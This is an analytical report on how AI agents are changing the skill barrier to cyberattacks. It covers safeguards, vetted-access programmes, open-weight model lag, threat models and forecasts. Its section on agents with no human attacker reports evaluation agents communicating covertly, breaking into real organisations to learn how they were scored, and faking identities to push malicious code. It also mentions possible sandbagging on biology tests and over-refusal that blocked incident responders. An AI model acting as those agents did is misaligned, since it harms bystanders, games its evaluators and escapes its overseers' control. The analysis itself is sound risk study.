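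### Running a criminal business

Much of the work in a criminal business is routine. Somebody has to keep the servers running, answer customers and affiliates, collect payments and replace whatever the police or hosting companies have taken down. WannaCry's makers apparently had to send out each unlocking code by hand, which would have taken a lot of work if most of their victims had paid. Little of this work is intellectually demanding, but a business that neglects it loses customers or doesn't get paid.

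Agents look well suited to some of the coordination. In the 44-agent campaign in Japan and the ARTEX campaign that Check Point studied, software coordinated work that might otherwise have needed a team. These campaigns are good evidence that an attacker can do without some employees, but not that an agent could run a group like Conti, which had a payroll and internal disputes to manage.

The median successful attack on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours, but a criminal business has to last for months. Its owner must also deal with money launderers, sellers of stolen passwords and rivals, and he can't go to court if they cheat him. The study of underground forums isn't evidence about this, because it concerned writing code rather than managing a business. The attack evaluations also don't test whether an agent can build a criminal's reputation or judge somebody else's. A beginner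 who steals data for his own amusement, or wipes a network out of spite, doesn't need that ability.

### Safeguards and vetted access

The other obstacle is getting a capable agent that will help. Anyone has been able to use GPT-6 Astra since September, but it is hard to get it to attack anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

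OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that screen for misuse, and sets stricter limits for accounts that seem risky. It also looks for abuse after the event so that it can disrupt attackers. The model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get round its protections, though the share of attackers who fail could be higher or lower. A persistent attacker will make more than one request, but a long attack needs many useful answers, and the company may notice him in the meantime.

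Safeguards that stop attackers also stop people who defend networks, because both need to find flaws and test whether they matter. In August 2026 many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The security vendor Conscia recounts that Hugging Face's responders asked hosted models to analyse the evidence, but the models' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not reliably tell incident response from an attack. The team had to use an open-weight model on its own computers.

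Developers have tried to solve this problem by checking who the user is. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the screening programs from general models for approved defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5 per cent of the time for the public and 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, complied 95.0 per cent of the time. So for these requests, most of the restraint came from the model's training and hardly any from the screening. The test did not measure how often the answers worked.

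Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors what they do and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. OpenAI has since added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a newer security model, to Daybreak and promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

Anthropic began more restrictively. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software. The project added about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, but in October the company introduced three tiers of vetted access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026),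 says that this programme absorbed Glasswing and that higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. An individual researcher can apply for the tier for defensive work, but only organisations can get the one for simulated attacks.

Vetting depends on who people are and whom they work for as well as what they know, so a talented teenager with no employer may get less help than a mediocre security firm. Vetting also makes approved accounts worth stealing. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic is requiring phishing-resistant logins for its defensive tier by 15 December. These precautions are sensible because there is already an illegal trade in access to models.

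### How far behind are open-weight models?

The protection that comes from restricting closed models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag by matching each open model to the older closed model it most resembles. The estimate is 4 to 7 months, depending on the test.

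| AISI's comparison | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 separate cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a range attempt using 100 million tokens | $46, against about $85 for either Opus model | $1.19, against about $85 |
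| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

The lag was longer on the ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, but AISI trusts that estimate less because it had far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The models' own safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

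A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 months behind the leader would manage tasks a little over half as long, and one 7 months behind would manage tasks about a third as long. The difference grows if the leading models suddenly improve, as they did in April, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat that jump on the same schedule.

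The prices are low enough that few attackers will be unable to pay them. For the cost of one attempt with Opus, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts may produce a success if the model fails because of random mistakes, but they won't help if it is incapable of an essential step. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled on the range because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

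NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, judged that open-weight models will likely reach capability comparable to that of the models that beat Zero Energy during 2027. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months for open models gives similar dates. An open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. One as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, would arrive between March and June. The same lag puts an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, so attackers may already have one or may soon get it.

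### Does control over models replace scarce skill?

If agents can supply most of an attacker's skill, the companies that control the best agents can influence who is able to attack. Their safeguards arguably now prevent some of the attacks that a lack of skill used to prevent. Zero Energy supports this for well-protected targets. If the public versions of the models that beat it had no safeguards, a beginner might need only $168, the cost of a typical successful run.

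Control over the strongest models does little to protect companies with poor security, such as those that leave passwords exposed. The man who breached 14 companies used products that anyone can buy, and criminals have run ARTEX with cheaper Chinese models. Some agents have even got into real systems without being told to attack them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recounts that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

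Control over models also differs from scarce skill in that it takes constant work to maintain. Skill spread slowly, as people were trained one by one, but the release of a single open-weight model can make safeguards irrelevant for everyone on the same day, and the copies can't be recalled. However, developers can give defenders access before attackers, whereas scarce skill held back both.

Critics object that this protection won't last. In June Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance had just urged organisations to prepare, and he thought it believed such capabilities could no longer be limited to well-meaning users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, because safeguards fail against people who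 control open-weight models or develop their own capabilities. It still proposes restricting agents built for attack to audited cyber ranges.

Control over models can still help defenders, although the critics who call it "moot" are probably right that the best current capabilities will spread. A few months' delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws that the next open model could find. Dennis calls this control a "show slower", and AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

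Defenders have used some of that time to find and fix flaws. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. AISI spent two weeks using several models to check a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed a mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

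But finding flaws is now easier than repairing them. Anthropic says progress depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and repair flaws, and it acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. The models keep finding more flaws, but suppose software makers had a fixed backlog of 10,000 and could repair 1,500 a month. After 4 months 4,000 would remain, and after 7 months none would, so the difference between AISI's lower and upper estimates of the lag could matter a great deal.

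Martin also reports the view of Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a criminal loses little if his agent crashes a victim's server, while a company has to worry that an agent repairing its systems will crash them.

A patch also protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. When WannaCry struck, many English hospitals still hadn't installed the patch after weeks of warnings.

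## Which threat models does the evidence support, and which does it weaken?

Organisations preparing for AI misuse have to decide which attackers to defend against. Installing security patches quickly may stop a beginner's agent but not a foreign intelligence service, and checking customers' identities won't stop an agent that attacks a bystander without being told to. The five threat models below make different assumptions about how much skill an attack needs and who supplies it, so the same evidence can support one and weaken another.

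| Actor | Harm | Skill assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of novices | Theft and disruption at poorly maintained organisations | Only a lack of skill held them back, and an agent supplies enough of it | Possible, with one good case; no evidence yet of large numbers |
| Existing criminals | Familiar kinds of theft and extortion, with more victims | They have the skill, but not enough time | Best supported |
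| States | Espionage and sabotage against more targets, or harder ones | They have skilled staff, but too few | Well supported for more targets, less so for harder ones |
| One unskilled person | Loss of power, water or another essential service | An agent can supply every skill, including knowledge of the plant | Weak for deliberate sabotage; plausible for disruption through ransomware |
| An agent with no human attacker | Break-ins at bystanders' systems | The agent has the skill and also chooses the target | Has happened in tests; frequency in ordinary use unknown |

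### Novices and neglected systems

The man who breached 14 companies relied on an agent for nearly all the technical skill, and RAND's test of agents suggests that many other people could get similar help against systems with known flaws. Neglected systems, which were fairly safe when few people had the patience to search them, are now at particular risk. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

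There is much less evidence that large numbers of novices have become attackers. Nobody has counted them, and the recent rise in attacks could come from existing attackers trying more targets. Unskilled people were using ready-made scripts to attack neglected systems long before agents existed, so some of the people who now use agents were attackers already. Many others who could steal with an agent presumably don't want to. Arrests would be the best evidence of new entrants, but investigations take time and criminals have had ARTEX only since the summer.

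The strength of safeguards also affects novices, probably more than experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted what its newest models refuse after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. He adds that this only partly solved the problem. The number of novices who can get help from the best models could therefore rise or fall with each release, even if the models' ability stays the same.

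### Criminals and states that already have the skill

The evidence best supports the threat model in which existing criminals work at greater scale, because this model requires the least of AI. These criminals already know how to attack and make money from it, so an agent only has to save them time. The 2025 extortion campaign, the operators in Japan and the campaign Check Point studied all fit this pattern, though nobody knows how experienced some of the attackers were.

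It is less certain how much harm the extra attacks do. Ten criminals who each search the internet for the same old flaw will find mostly the same victims, so ten times as many searches won't produce ten times as many thefts. Agents may also replace some attacks that people would have carried out by hand. That could help reconcile two NCSC statements from November. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. Three weeks later the agency announced its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. AI-assisted attacks can increase faster than attacks overall, but attackers may instead have become busier in the meantime, or the NCSC may have received more reports.

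States also have skilled attackers, but usually too few. AI can help them attack more targets or harder ones. The evidence for more targets is good, since the Chinese group that Anthropic detected in 2025 targeted about thirty organisations while an agent did most of the work. The best evidence for harder targets is Zero Energy, which is a simulation. No public case yet shows a state using AI to break into a target it could not breach before.

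Agents might help a state with no cyber force even more. Such states have mostly bought access from private firms, and an agent could provide it for less. This is plausible, but the attackers in the documented state cases seem to have had capable staff already.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year, Computer Weekly reports. He also said the NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be combined, and neither is about AI. But they suggest that an infrastructure company should worry more about a state with better tools than about a newcomer.

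### One person and the power grid

An unskilled person who wants to shut down a power grid needs far more from an agent than a thief does. He has to break in, reach the control systems, and understand them well enough to cause a failure that the operators can't quickly reverse, all before anyone stops him. Agents can now often break in and sometimes reach the control systems. Cooling Tower is only weak evidence about whether they understand those systems well enough to cause such a failure.

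An invented example shows why great progress on some of these abilities may not be enough. Suppose an attack needs five independent abilities. Without an agent, the attacker has a 0.1 chance of managing each of the first three and a 0.05 chance for each of the last two, so he succeeds about once in 400,000 attempts. An agent raises the first three chances to 0.9 but leaves the others at 0.05. His chance of success is 729 times as high, but still only about one in 550.

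| Assumption | Success without an agent | Success with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent abilities, one attempt | 0.00025% | 0.18% |
| The same, with 1,000 independent attempts | 0.25% | 84% |
| Anyone who has one of the last two abilities has both | 0.005% | 3.6% |
| One attacker in 20 already has all five; nobody else has either of the last two | 5% | 5% |
| The agent also raises the fourth ability to 0.9 | 0.00025% | 3.3% |

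If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises steeply with the number of attempts. Whether they are independent depends on what a chance of 0.05 means. If an attacker gets something right by luck one time in 20, repeated attempts improve his chances. If only one person in 20 has the ability, anyone who lacks it will fail every time. In that case, 1,000 attempts by one randomly chosen person would succeed at most 0.25 per cent of the time, while single attempts by 1,000 different people would still produce at least one success 84 per cent of the time.

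Attacks on thousands of small companies are closer to the first case, because each company is different and a failed attack on one rarely puts the others on alert. A country has few power grids, and an attacker who doesn't understand how one works still won't understand it on his next attempt. By then, the operators may also have fixed the weakness he used.

Correlation between the abilities can make an agent more or less useful. If the last two abilities always occur together, the attacker's chance with an agent is 20 times as high as when they are independent. But if the few people who have those two abilities already have the other three, the agent doesn't help them, and everyone else still can't succeed. Precise sabotage may be roughly like this, since an organisation that can find out how a particular plant works can probably hire people to break into it.

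Unlike sabotage, locking a utility's office computers with ransomware takes no knowledge of the plant. In the example, the attacker would no longer need the last two abilities and would have a 73 per cent chance of success. There is no documented case of a lone novice using an agent to disrupt an essential service by either method. The evidence weakens the sabotage version of this threat model, but it offers little reassurance to infrastructure companies whose plants can't run without the office network.

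### Agents with no human attacker

In the first four threat models, somebody wants to attack, but in July 2026 agents attacked real organisations without being asked to. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

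On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring caught a smaller incident in AISI's own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says researchers had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges. Across 10 of the 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions that agents took outside the task and against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

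These figures imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, went wrong. That rate is unreliable because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. A human reviewer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

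AISI's test setup partly explains the agents' misbehaviour. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to solve it. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

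AISI points out that the public doesn't get models in this configuration. But a criminal might set one up this way, since he can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and connect it to the internet, and he is unlikely to monitor it as closely as AISI did. A novice who tells an agent to rob one company could end up attacking others he has never heard of. The first and last threat models would then overlap, and investigators would struggle to work out what he had intended.

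The skill barrier used to protect bystanders from other people's software as well as from criminals, because software that couldn't hack couldn't do so by accident. Agents that can hack remove that protection. Models from four developers reached real systems during tests over the summer, so the problem isn't specific to one company's training. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which suggests that it sees staying in scope as a separate problem from refusing criminals' requests.

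The incidents also bear on the kinds of know-how that agents are expected to learn last. The fake identities failed to persuade the reviewer, which is consistent with judging people being hard to learn, though one failure is very little evidence. But about 700 agents worked together without a manager. Criminals need organisations partly because their colleagues may cheat or talk to the police, and copies of a model working on the same task may have much less reason to do either.

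Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would attack anyone. They do show that an agent can attack without needing a skilled or malicious person.

### How skill enters formal risk estimates

Verdicts such as "plausible" and "well supported" don't measure how much harm a government should expect. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the expected economic damage per year from nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They did this first for a world with little or no AI and then for attackers who use it.

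Skill affects these estimates in three ways. Each scenario has a type of attacker, on a scale from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions). Skill also affects the chance of success, which Murray and colleagues built up from the separate steps of an attack, much as in the five-ability example. Finally, it affects the number of attackers. An amateur whose agent lets him carry out an OC3 attack would presumably count as an extra attacker in an OC3 scenario.

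Moderate increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 200 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, it rises to about $51 million.

Nine cybersecurity experts numerically estimated the effect of AI in one of the scenarios, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated it again. They were asked to link each estimate to AI's performance on two sets of security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success.

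Some of that difference is arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. In the invented case, an expert who thinks AI will increase the number of attackers by a tenth expects $11 million of damage, and one who thinks AI will multiply it by ten expects $100 million. But the experts also disagree because they lack data. To predict how many people will start attacking once they no longer need the skill, they have to know how many already want to. Tests of AI models can't measure that, and there is little evidence about the intentions of people who have never attacked anyone.

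The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so their estimates are least certain for the most capable AI, which is the kind that now matters. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts mostly predicted less damage than the human experts and were more confident, especially about highly capable AI. Their agreement with one another isn't very reassuring, because similar models may make the same mistakes.

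In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected damage was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and considerably higher if AI could do every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase. AI didn't consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse, which fits the mixed results of the studies comparing novices with experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The method is still useful because people who disagree about AI misuse can use it to find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about something else.

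AI developers mostly take a simpler approach. Their safety frameworks define levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. These definitions make different assumptions about skill, depending on the developer. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, included a level very close to the fourth threat model, at which an AI model could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure.

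OpenAI's 2025 framework puts more weight on what the model can do by itself. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The user's skill hardly matters at the Critical level, because the user contributes little more than the goal.

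OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that AISI said its Zero Energy results support that rating for Astra. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, which has the same rating, did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right, since "well-protected" covers a wide range of networks and Zero Energy had no security team. To judge its own risk, a company would need to know where its network falls in that range.

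Murray and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind measure ability rather than risk. The Critical rating describes what the model could do with its safeguards off, not how many people will get past them, whom those people will attack or how much damage they will do. The rating is a good reason to restrict a model, but it isn't enough to determine which of the five threat models the restrictions should address.

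### How the NCSC's forecasts have fared

Forecasts also test threat models, because the forecaster had to commit to one before seeing what happened. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published in January 2024, judged that more sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to remain restricted to attackers with access to good training data and other substantial resources. By September 2025 the Chinese espionage group was using Claude Code. The group may well have had such resources, but it didn't need to train its own model.

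In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means roughly a 25 to 35 per cent chance, so a single such attack wouldn't prove the forecast unreasonable. The agency had also warned that technical surprise was likely.

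Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "advanced" means. The agents in Check Point's study needed no instructions after the set-up, but they used familiar weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra beat a well-secured network on its own, but only in a simulation. No public evidence yet shows an agent doing the same to a real company with a good security team. The forecast may still be correct about real attacks, but it probably underestimated how soon models would be able to carry them out. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin.

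Other parts of the 2025 forecast have held up well. The NCSC expected criminals to adapt commercial security-testing tools and offer AI-enabled tools as a service, which would help novices "from a low base". It also expected more attacks through known flaws on systems that their owners hadn't updated. The frameworks in use since the summer, which use cheap models against familiar targets, are close to what it described. The NCSC also expected the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, already down to days, to shrink further. In the PHP case, the first attempts at exploitation came before public disclosure, though few attackers are known to have succeeded.

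The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from November 2026, looks ahead to 2028. At the launch of its annual review that month, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Martin reports that it also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC considers it likely that attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by the same date.

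These judgements focus more than the 2025 forecast on what attackers will do with AI, and less on whether it will work. They mostly concern existing criminals and states, and none of them depends on a lone novice sabotaging a power station. The ransomware prediction is easy to fulfil, since one attack anywhere in Britain's critical infrastructure would be enough, even if the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

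All of these judgements came before the Zero Energy results. Within a month the NCSC called AI's progress a "major step change", so the November dates are probably conservative. A forecast to 2028 also has to allow for open-weight models of similar ability, which the agency now expects during 2027.

### The argument for defenders

According to Martin, the same annual review argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or operate the network, so they can install sensors, change the network and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, whereas an attacker has to work out most of this from inside. Defenders also start with the kind of local knowledge that was so expensive to acquire for Stuxnet. An AI that works for them can have the network plans, access to the staff and as much time as it needs.

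Early results from DROMOS, a British government project, give some support to this argument. The project began as a four-week pilot that used leading AI models to look for weaknesses in the government's networks. The government then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. Ministers have set aside £70 million for a planned centre that will look for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents.

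Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, is more pessimistic about the near future. Martin recounts his argument that attackers' problems are mostly technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent can check whether an exploit worked, but a defender's agent often has no clear sign of success because nobody can be sure an attack would otherwise have happened. Its mistakes can also disrupt live systems, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

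Agents will therefore probably learn to defend more slowly than they learned to attack. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising intelligence for analysts. He suggests judging other uses partly by how far their effects would reach and whether anyone could reverse them.

The NCSC's two positions are compatible if the advantage goes only to organisations that use it, and the agency says the advantage "is not a given". In 2025 it expected a divide between systems that kept up with AI and a large proportion that did not. It says ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen since. As AI improves, a well-run company facing a targeted attack may become safer, while a neglected one becomes easier to attack. Defenders could then gain on average even as the number of victims grows.

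The argument that local knowledge helps defenders is hardest to apply to small organisations, because many have nobody who understands their network. They need suppliers to deliver safer products and install patches for them. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Such liability would give suppliers more reason to do both.

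### Why cyber results don't carry over to laboratory weapons

The cyber results are poor evidence that agents could replace as much of the skill needed to make a biological weapon, because an agent can attack a computer by itself, but somebody still has to do the handwork in a laboratory.

Trial and error also works less well in a laboratory than on a computer. A failed experiment may use up days and scarce materials without revealing what went wrong. Checking its result is harder than checking whether a server has accepted a command, and weapon-makers can't keep testing their product without endangering themselves or attracting attention. Finally, a working exploit is a file that anyone can copy, whereas a laboratory has to make its product again each time.

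OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical capabilities. It defines the levels separately for each field, so the comparison is rough. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating for biology, but isn't confident.

The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is more informative because both models were tested in both fields. The newer model cut the median time for Zero Energy by nearly two-thirds. On OpenAI's biological tests, it did slightly worse at the High level and improved only slightly at the Critical level. Progress in cyber attack can evidently be much faster than progress in biology. However, Mowshowitz worries that the models may recognise such tests and deliberately do badly, in which case the biological scores would understate their abilities.

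Some of the cyber evidence does carry over to biology. Planning, reading the literature and finding errors in a design are similar work in both fields, and the reanalysis of the biology trial found that bad advice had caused failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Better models could remove that part of the barrier, but the manual work would remain. Automated laboratories that take instructions from software would make the two fields more alike, because an agent could act on its own advice and learn from the results. How much this matters depends on how many steps such laboratories can perform and which customers they accept, and tests on a cyber range can't measure either.
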